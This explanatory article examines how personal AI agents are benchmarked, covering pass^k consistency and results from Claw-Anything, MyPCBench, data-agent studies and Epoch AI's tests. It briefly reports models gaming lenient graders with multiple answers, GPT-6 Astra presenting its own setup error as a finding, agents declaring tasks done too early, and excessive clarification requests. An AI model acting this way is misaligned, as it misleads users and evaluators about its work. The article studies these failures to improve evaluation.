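Someone who asks an agent to email Leila the address for a dinner needs the right address to reach the right Leila. If the agent gets any step wrong, it has failed the task, so small error rates compound over several steps. An agent that gets each of four steps right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes only about 66 per cent of requests.

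### How to test a whole task

In most tests of whole tasks, including STAGE-Claw, researchers set up simulated accounts, give the agent a request and check the final state of the accounts. For the dinner request, the sent folder should have one new message containing 9 Quay Road and addressed to the sister, not the other Leila. STAGE-Claw ran each task only once. Other researchers reset the accounts and run the same request again, because a model can take different steps each time.

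A program can check an address but can't easily judge whether a summary covers the main points, so many tests use a language model to grade part of the result. Researchers also have to choose a pass mark. *CoworkEnv* (2026) and *Reward Engine* (2026) both use Claw-Eval, a test of 300 tasks for agents like OpenClaw, and count a run as a pass if it scores at least 75 out of 100. With such a pass mark, an agent could send the right email, give the calendar entry the wrong title and still pass.

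### One try, several tries and every try

Three measures summarise repeated runs:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks the agent solves in a single try.
- pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of *k* tries.
- pass^k is the share it solves in all *k* tries.

If an agent solves a particular task with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k

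A test's overall score is the average over its tasks, so it depends on how success is spread among them. For example, one agent might have a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Always solves half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

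The second agent is far more useful to someone who delegates a weekly chore, such as emailing the babysitter next week's hours every Friday, because they can learn which chores it handles and delegate only those. Pass^k matters most to them. Under pass@4, a month would count as a success even if the babysitter got the right hours once and the wrong hours three times.

A high pass@k is useful when the user can easily check and discard results, for example when choosing between three drafts, but it is less useful when each failed attempt sends an email.

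An agent needs a very high success rate to do a weekly chore reliably. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it has only a 7 per cent chance of getting through 52 weeks without an error. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 59 per cent.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In July, *ClawTrack* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 highest on pass@3, at 76.4 per cent, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 highest on pass^3, at 51.1 per cent. An improvement can also affect the two measures differently. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent that retains lessons from its mistakes. On 161 Claw-Eval tasks, this raised pass@3 from 73.9 to 80.7 per cent and pass^3 from 51.6 to 64.6 per cent, so the agent solved more tasks and was more consistent.

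### Claw-Anything: three months of a simulated life

*Claw-Anything* (2026), published in May, tests agents that can reach most of a person's digital life. The researchers built each life and its tasks as follows:

1. They started with a short description of an invented person. One is Abdullah Rashid, a senior engineer on a Saudi construction project who works for six weeks at a time and then has two weeks off. His family lives in Amman.
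2. A language model added events in rounds and wrote the records each would leave in email, calendars and other services. Some events were noise, such as an email the person drafted and then discarded.
3. At chosen points, the software froze the accounts. A model then wrote a request, a reference solution and a grading program.
4. Automatic checks removed tasks that referred to missing tools or had no solution.
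5. For the final 200 tasks, a strong agent tried to carry out the reference solution, and people checked that the request, accounts and grader fitted together.

The accounts cover more than three months and contain about 192,000 words per task, 108,000 in the services and 84,000 in activity logs. The agent can search all of this but does not have it all in its context at once. Each task involves 10.1 services on average. Six earlier tests had about 2,000 to 12,000 words per task, and none averaged more than four services.

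The researchers based the tasks on the kinds of conflicts that occur in real life, such as overlapping appointments or a purchase the person can't afford. In one type of task, the calendar looks normal, but a chat message shows that the plan has changed. The agent has to look for the message without a hint, as it would for Priya's second email.

Three-quarters of the tasks need only text commands. The other 50 also require the agent to operate an Android phone through its screen. Grading used fixed rules and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a correct outcome passed however the agent reached it. The table shows the scores from May 2026.

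| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 53.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.8% | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.7% | 47.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.8% | 44.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 42.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.5 solved about a third of the tasks in a single try (pass@1) and a fifth of them in all three tries. Its pass@1 lead over Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 is small enough to be due to chance. Scores were higher on *WildClawBench*, one of the earlier tests, which has about 2,600 words per task. Its May 2026 technical report gives a best overall score of 62.2 per cent, and later runs reached 67.2 per cent. The tasks and scoring also differ, so account size may explain only part of the gap.

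The phone tasks lowered the averages. GPT-5.5 solved 40.2 per cent of the text-only tasks and 17.3 per cent of those that needed the phone, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40.0 and 7.3 per cent. The text-only figures are probably the better guide to how well an agent such as Spark performs when it uses Gmail and Calendar through tool calls.

Agents most commonly failed by finding the relevant information but not acting on it correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than other models to ask for too much clarification or get stuck in a loop. Invented information was comparatively rare.

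### What the Claude Opus 4.7 scores reveal

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31.8 per cent of the tasks in a single try. If all the tasks were equally hard and the tries were independent, the formulas would give

pass@3 = 1 − 0.682³ = 68% and pass^3 = 0.318³ = 3%

The observed figures were 48.0 and 13.5 per cent. Fewer tasks succeeded at least once, and more succeeded every time.

If pass@1 is the average of the same three tries, the three percentages determine how the 200 tasks were distributed. A pass@3 of 48.0 per cent means that the agent completed 96 tasks at least once and never completed the other 104. A pass^3 of 13.5 per cent means that it completed 27 tasks every time. Those 27 tasks account for 81 of the about 191 successes in the 600 runs. The other 110 came from the remaining 69 tasks, so the agent must have completed 41 of them twice and 28 once.

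| Successes in three tries | Claude Opus 4.7 | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 tasks | 63 tasks |
| One | 28 tasks | 89 tasks |
| Two | 41 tasks | 41 tasks |
| Three | 27 tasks | 6 tasks |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved some tasks reliably and others almost never. The difference in difficulty between phone and text-only tasks explains only a little of this variation. If all tasks within each group were equally hard, pass@3 would still be 64 per cent and pass^3 only 5 per cent.

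Based on these counts, Claude Opus 4.7 had a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at a task again after one success, twice its average success rate, but only a 66 per cent chance after two. If a user stopped checking a weekly task after two successes, the agent would have made an error in the third week about one time in three, compared with about one time in seven for GPT-5.5.

After Claude Opus 4.7 had failed a task twice, its third attempt succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. At that point, the user would do better to change the request or do the task by hand than to retry it unchanged.

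### Longer histories and unprompted help

An agent cannot do many of these tasks without broad access. When the researchers removed the activity history from tasks that depended on it, pass@1 fell from 21.0 per cent to zero. It fell from 24.0 per cent to zero when they removed the tools for tasks that spanned several services.

But when agents had access to everything, their scores fell as the history got longer, as tasks involved more services, and as the accounts contained more irrelevant events or more contradictions. The agent has to narrow the search itself, for example by starting with the people and dates in the request. If the user narrowed it by disconnecting accounts, the agent might lose access to Priya's second message.

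An agent connected to many services also needs instructions for many tools, and these take up space in its context. In one comparison, the researchers either put the full instructions for every tool into the context or gave only short descriptions and let the agent load the instructions it wanted. With short descriptions, pass@1 fell from 43.0 to 26.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 29.3 to 14.0 per cent for GLM-5, while Qwen3.6-27B lost only one point. Developers of agents like Spark, which can link to more than 50 outside services, face the same choice.

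Some tasks tested whether agents could help without being asked. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals to look through the user's accounts and suggest something useful. In the dinner example, an agent might notice on Thursday that the calendar still has Alder Street and offer to change it. Agents passed 6.7 per cent of these tasks, which required them to notice that something needed doing, compared with 25.9 per cent of tasks with an explicit request. Users may never discover this kind of failure, because they didn't ask for anything.

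### MyPCBench: requests adapted from OpenClaw users

Claw-Anything's requests come from a language model, whereas *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, June 2026) started from requests people had made to their agents. Jang, Jang and colleagues read 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased requests from OpenClaw's Discord community. They removed near-duplicates, requests that a simulated computer can't carry out, such as "call my mom", and requests that needed other apps. An AI coding agent adapted the rest to one invented user, which left 184 tasks.

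The user is Michael Scott, who manages a paper company's branch in the American sitcom *The Office*. His computer has 17 web applications that imitate services such as Gmail, Slack, Uber and Chase, and he is already logged in to all of them. They contain 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders, among other records.

One event leaves matching records in several places. *MYPCBENCH* (2026), an earlier draft of the paper, gives the example of a dinner with his girlfriend, Holly, which appears as a restaurant reservation, a calendar entry, a bank charge, searches for romantic restaurants and a panicked message asking a colleague what to wear. The researchers also planted contradictions to test whether agents read all the sources.

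Agents worked mainly by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, though they could also enter text commands. Each had a limit of 100 turns. The coding agent also wrote between 3 and 13 criteria for each task, which the researchers then checked. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used the full record of actions and screenshots to judge whether each criterion was met, one at a time. A task counted as fully solved only if it met every criterion.

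Claude Opus 4.6 did best in June, fully solving 55.4 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 39.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 29.3 per cent. Each model had one try per task, so these figures are comparable to pass@1 and do not measure how consistently a model solves the same task. With 184 tasks, chance could move the top score by about seven points in either direction.

The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did on each type of request, using the breakdown in the earlier draft.

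| Type of request | Example | Tasks | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer a habit | What do I usually tip on food delivery? | 11 | 82% |
| Take one action | Send Pam $100 and add a note | 64 | 66% |
| Total or report | Rank the people I sent money to in the last two months | 23 | 57% |
| Look up a fact | What is my airline loyalty tier? | 13 | 54% |
| Take several linked actions | Find members for a fan club, write an invitation and book a watch party | 48 | 44% |
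| Compare several sources | Can I afford both of the trips I have booked? | 25 | 40% |

These two figures rest on only 13 and 11 tasks, so they are weak evidence that looking up a fact is harder than inferring a habit.

Agents failed most often on long tasks that spanned many applications. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 66 per cent of the tasks that needed one application and 36 per cent of the 22 tasks that needed seven or more. GPT-5.5 solved only one of those 22, and three of the six models solved none. Agents may have failed some long tasks only because of the turn limit, since Claude Opus 4.6 was still completing tasks as it approached 100 steps.

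Jang and colleagues sorted the unmet criteria by cause. In 354 cases, the agent declared the task finished too early, and in 323 it never opened an application it needed. It gave up after a superficial error, such as a slow page, in 129 cases, left a file incomplete in 47 and invented information about the user in 31. One agent visited nine applications but not the one where it was supposed to reserve a table.

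### Scores since June

Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking from 15 July, includes newer models and gives higher scores for most of the original ones.

| Model | Fully solved, June paper | Fully solved, 15 July | Average steps, June | Average steps, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 62.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 58.2% | 46.5 | 46.5 |
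| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 55.4% | – | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 50.5% | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 45.1% | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 23.9% | 43.7 | 49.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11 points although its average number of steps did not change, which suggests that the researchers graded the same runs again with a different judge or corrected criteria. GPT-5.5's average number of steps did change, so its gain of 16 points probably reflects new runs. Changes to the test moved some scores by more than the four points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude Opus 4.6.

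Those two Claude models also worked under different conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 had a limit of 200 steps and no text commands. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August, reports its score. The paper's own model, Qwen-CUA, fully solved 58.7 per cent of the tasks under the same limit. Overall scores can hide large differences between types of task. On tasks labelled "contradiction", GPT-5.5 fully solved 69 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 62 per cent and Qwen-CUA 31 per cent.

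In September, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (*cua-speedrun*, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 38 of the 184 tasks. It scored between 88.3 and 93.6 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it did. Each task took 8 to 10 minutes and cost $4.33 to $4.81. These scores include credit for partly completed tasks, so they are not comparable with the 62.0 per cent of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.8 per cent on all 184 tasks.

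Partial credit makes agents look closer to finishing the job than they are. On the July leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 83.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.1 per cent, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 fully solved was 13 percentage points lower. If an agent plans a trip and books the flight but not the hotel, the user still has to find and fix the omission.

Aggarwal and colleagues also measured consistency by running GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from a different test, OSWorld. It covers general computer work, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet, and does not involve a user's personal history. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its pass@1 was 87.2 per cent and its pass@5 was 88.0 per cent, and the counts imply a pass^5 of 84 per cent. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the same pass@1 would have given a pass^5 of about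 50 per cent.

On these tasks, one success predicted the next with about 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on Claw-Anything. The newer model may be more consistent, or results may vary less because the tasks are simpler. Running GPT-6 Astra several times on Claw-Anything would help to separate the two explanations.

### How close the tests come to real use

The simulated accounts are smaller and tidier than real ones. Claw-Anything's 192,000 words are roughly 250,000 tokens, about a quarter of Gemini 3's context, whereas Google reports that real users' emails and photos often exceed that context by orders of magnitude. In MyPCBench, software generates a trip's matching records together, while a real trip might leave a booking in a partner's account and no calendar entry. Agents using simulated services also avoid many of the expired logins and redesigned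 pages found on the real web.

MyPCBench has only one user, a well-known character from *The Office*. A model trained on text about the show may be able to identify Pam and Holly without searching, an advantage it would not have with the two Leilas. The earlier draft also warns that results may not carry over to other kinds of people or computers, and that a fictional character's records do not test how agents handle truly sensitive information.

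The mix of tasks also affects the scores. Removing near-duplicates makes a test more varied, but it gives a request that thousands of people make every day the same weight as one that a single enthusiast made once. Claw-Anything builds its tasks around conflicts. So neither 34.5 nor 55.4 per cent estimates the share of a typical user's requests that would succeed. If most people ask mainly for simple things, the true share could be much higher.

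Graders can wrongly fail an agent as well as wrongly pass one. In the earlier MyPCBench draft, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved project information with 55 text commands but failed a criterion because it had not opened the projects on the screen, even though a user who only wanted the information would not have minded.

Lenient grading can also inflate scores. Mercor (2026), a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, found in July that some models scored higher by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, because its grading criteria checked only whether the correct answer was present. Under such a criterion, an email that listed both 14 Alder Street and 9 Quay Road would pass, even though the sister would not know which address to go to. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that gave multiple answers in this way.

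Two other tests are more realistic in some respects. *RealClawBench* (June 2026) rebuilt 281 cases from real OpenClaw sessions and graded them with fixed programs instead of a model, but the users were software developers. ClawBench sends agents to 144 live websites to do 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases and booking appointments. It blocks the final submission for safety, so it doesn't test whether the shop or clinic would have accepted the order or booking. According to Steel.dev, the best of seven models completed 33.3 per cent of the tasks in the first results, from April.

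| Test | Accounts | Source of requests | Grader | Tries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-Anything* | Invented people, simulated services | Language model | Rules and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 |
| Jang and colleagues | One fictional user, 17 imitation apps | Adapted from OpenClaw users | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 |
| *RealClawBench* | Workspaces rebuilt from real sessions | Software developers | Fixed programs | 3 |

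None of these tests uses real people's full accounts, as the reporters who tried Spark did. A user can get closer to those conditions by repeating a weekly chore on their own accounts and checking the agent's drafts before anything goes out. This can take many weeks, because an agent that fails one week in four would still produce ten correct drafts in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

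## Which failures shrink as models improve

If an agent emails Leila the old address, the model may have picked the wrong one of Priya's messages, an error a better model would probably avoid. The software may instead have searched an old copy of the mailbox, and a better model might avoid that error if it noticed the copy's age. If Priya announced the change only by phone, even a better model couldn't avoid the error without asking the user.

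The three emails would be identical, so researchers have to find the cause by changing the model, the software around it, or the information it receives, one at a time. Nakayashiki did this by making sure that models saw the record behind an outdated note.

The effect of a weakness in the software can also depend on the model. In *Claw-Anything*, having to look up tool instructions badly hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance but hardly affected Qwen3.6-27B's.

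### Data agents from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, September 2026) compared three generations of OpenAI models as data agents, which answer plain-language questions by querying databases. The models were o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026), all run in the same software, Codex. The tests were TAG-Bench, whose questions combine calculation with general knowledge, and DAB, whose multi-step business questions require data from several databases.

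On DAB, GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 35 percentage points higher than o3 and took about a quarter as many steps. The researchers also compared Codex with software built specially for data questions. That software beat Codex on TAG-Bench when both used o3, but Codex did better on both tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that fixed procedures designed to help a weak model can hold back a strong one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the full code of the specialized software used on TAG-Bench is not public and the researchers rebuilt only part of it.

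GPT-5.6 Sol then read the run record for each wrong answer and assigned the error to one of five causes. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each cause for a personal agent.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Equivalent in a personal account |
|---|---|
| Misread the task or relied on a poor substitute | Treats the latest email that mentions dinner as the current plan |
| Used the wrong source, table, field or measure | Takes the address from last month's restaurant booking |
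| Mixed up records or identifiers | Writes to the other Leila |
| Filtered, added up or ranked wrongly | Counts an unfinished month as a full one |
| A command or tool failed | The mail search returns an error and the agent gives up |

Tool and command failures declined as the models improved. The first three causes accounted for more than 60 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors. Patel and colleagues say these causes reflect a lack of knowledge about a particular dataset, which a model can't get from training. GPT-5.6 Sol also spent a larger share of its steps finding out what the databases contained than earlier models did.

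However, lack of knowledge can account for a larger share of failures even as it causes fewer of them. Suppose an older model fails 60 tasks in 100, 24 of them for lack of knowledge, and a newer one fails 25, 15 of them for lack of knowledge. The share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while the number falls from 24 to 15. The first cause in the table is also ambiguous, since a model can misread a task even when it has all the knowledge it needs. And a model that misunderstood a question may be unreliable at explaining why its answer was wrong.

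### What the agent's notes contained

To test whether stored knowledge helps, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the records of 12 DAB runs, one for each set of databases, along with feedback on which answers were correct. The model wrote notes for itself, and the software added them to the prompt for the other 42 questions. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, the equivalent of eight more correct answers. Writing the notes took less than three minutes and cost $1.09.

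This looks like strong support for the view that agents mainly lack knowledge of their surroundings, but the notes contained almost none. The instructions for writing them ruled out the names of datasets and details from the examples. The result was a page of working rules, such as these:

- Before combining two sources, test on a few records whether their identifiers match.
- Treat a missing record as "none" only if the source covers everyone.
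- Before naming the top few, check for a tie at the cut-off.

A second set of notes described the databases themselves. It was 64 times as long, took 57 minutes to write and cost $9.60. With these notes, the agent spent far fewer steps exploring, but its accuracy fell slightly. Patel and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied on the notes too heavily, or that 12 examples were too few.

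So the gain came mostly from better working habits. GPT-5.6 Sol could write and follow the rules, but it had not applied them consistently on its own. Future training could teach models these habits, and some of the errors classed as missing knowledge would then disappear. The gain might be smaller on unfamiliar data, because the 42 questions used the same databases as the 12 examples. The rules were also not completely general, since they mention code repositories and a specific type of moving average.

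### From databases to a mailbox

The working rules apply to personal accounts with little change. An empty Saturday in the calendar doesn't mean the user is free, because many people don't enter every plan. An agent that identifies people by email address rather than first name is less likely to write to the wrong person.

Learning such rules from experience is harder in a mailbox. GPT-5.6 Sol had feedback on which of its 12 answers were wrong, while a personal agent often gets none after a mistake. The user may not notice the mistake or may fix it by hand. An agent that treats a lack of feedback as approval could write rules based on its errors.

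A database also comes with a list of its tables and fields, which an agent can read in one step, but there is no such list for the facts in a mailbox. The work of describing a company's database can benefit hundreds of employees who query the same tables, whereas notes on one person's files help only that person. Personal notes also go out of date, as database notes do when tables change. Patel and colleagues propose, as one option, rechecking a note only when a request uses it. This would suit a personal agent because most of its notes are irrelevant to any one request.

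The decline in tool errors is the result least certain to carry over to personal agents. Data agents only read information and return an answer, while the agents in STAGE-Claw often went wrong when sending messages, sharing files or creating calendar entries.

In results published by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. This was still far from a perfect score, but it improved on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes per task.

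### What 1,500 successful runs taught a small model

Training offers another way to separate missing skill from missing knowledge. *Claw-Anything* generated 2,000 practice environments, collected 1,500 successful runs in them and trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on those runs. The trained model then attempted the 200 test tasks. The table compares its results with those of the original model and of Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model of the same size without this training.

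| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B after training | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 9.8% | 33.5% | 22.5% |
| pass@3 | 19.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| pass^3 | 2.0% | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| pass@1, text-only tasks | 10.0% | 38.4% | 24.0% |
| pass@1, tasks that need the phone | 9.3% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| Text read during the test (tokens) | 83.8 million | 117.8 million | 99.4 million |

Training brought a small open model almost level with GPT-5.5, which scored 34.5 per cent. The number of tasks the small model never solved in three tries fell from 162 to 96. It also became more consistent. Judging by the scores, its chance of repeating a success on the same task rose from about 42 per cent to about 64 per cent, the same figure as for Claude Opus 4.7.

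The gain could have come from the model learning a general skill or getting used to this particular simulation. It can't have come from knowledge of the users, because the practice environments and the test had different invented people. The test also didn't require facts that nobody had written down, since the researchers removed tasks that the agent could not solve with the information in the accounts.

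Two results suggest that the improvement reflects skill. Without these practice runs, Qwen3.6-27B scored 12.7 points higher than its predecessor, so more than half of the improvement could have come from ordinary progress in models. The trained model also read 41 per cent more text than before training, which suggests that it had learned to look further before acting, a habit that would also help in a real mailbox.

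Other details point towards familiarity with the test environment. The same pipeline produced the practice environments and the test, and both used the same simulated services. The trained model did no better than Qwen3.6-27B on phone tasks, but it scored 14 points higher on text-only tasks, where it called those services directly. Training on hundreds of successful calls to a simulated calendar teaches a model which fields to supply and how to interpret the calendar's error messages.

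Both explanations are probably partly right. Running the trained model on a test with different services, such as *WildClawBench*, would help show how much each contributes, but the paper reports results only on its own test. If most of the gain remained, the model would have learned a skill that transfers to other services. Until that is tested, the result doesn't show that a 27-billion-parameter model could match GPT-5.5 in someone's real accounts.

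The distinction matters less for a company such as Google. An agent working in Google Calendar needs to be familiar with that calendar, whereas familiarity with a simulated one is useless to a user.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on work its employees do. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

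Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its own staff, where 100 per cent means it could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean automation is 65 per cent complete, because models may meet the easier requirements and miss the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

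In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch graded the work by hand, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record when *The Epoch Brief* reported it on 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But the two models scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so someone choosing a model for a personal agent can't rely on such an index and would do better to try both on their own tasks. With so few tasks, though, one or two very good or bad results can move an average by several points.

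Several of the errors had causes other than missing background. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. It could have spotted the mistake from its own set-up. In the November research tasks, models tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. A personal agent with the same tendencies would be poor at checking its own drafts, even if it had access to every relevant email.

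The design errors are harder to classify. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer made a simple one from the same request. The model may lack judgement, or the examples may not have been enough, since a finished chart doesn't show what its designer decided to leave out.

### Will better models close the gap?

The best evidence that these failures will shrink is the speed of recent progress. Data agents gained more than 35 points on DAB in about a year and a half, with no software designed for the task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this step. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between October and November. Mollick (2026), who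 had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, but it is consistent with the decline in tool errors among data agents.

Better models can also make up for some missing knowledge by searching more thoroughly, writing better notes and working out from old bookings which restaurant is "the usual place". In these cases, the information is somewhere in the accounts, but the agent lacks the skill to make use of it.

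The opposing case rests on facts that are not in the accounts, such as whether Robb was at home when the buyer came. In Lucca's inbox study, two people relabelled 60 emails, and the counts of emails that needed a reply imply that each disagreed with the user on at least 13 of them, or 22 per cent. Both were intelligent and had no trouble understanding the text, so a better reader would not necessarily have done better.

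This sets a limit on what any model can do without asking. If a share *u* of requests depends on an unrecorded fact, and the agent guesses such facts correctly with probability *g*, its success rate can't exceed

1 − *u*(1 − *g*)

If one request in ten depends on a fact missing from the user's accounts, and the agent guesses right half the time, even a model that makes no other errors completes at most 95 per cent of requests. No study has measured the share of such requests, *u*, for personal agents. Simulated tests can't measure it because their designers make sure that the accounts contain the answer.

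An agent can get past the limit by asking the user, but how often it has to ask depends on the fact. It can ask once which Leila is the user's sister and store the answer, but it would have to ask whether the user is at home every time a buyer wants to collect something. Lasting facts should therefore cause fewer failures the longer someone uses an agent, whichever model it runs on, while temporary ones will keep requiring questions. Models could also get better at recognising when to ask.

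A fairly simple experiment could test the dispute directly. Users could write a short briefing for each request, containing whatever a close friend would know, and researchers could run older and newer models with and without it. If the briefing helped newer models less than older ones, the newer models would be finding or inferring the missing facts themselves. If it helped them just as much, the remaining failures would be ones that progress in models can't remove without the user's help. Patel and colleagues tried their notes only on GPT-5.6 Sol, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations.
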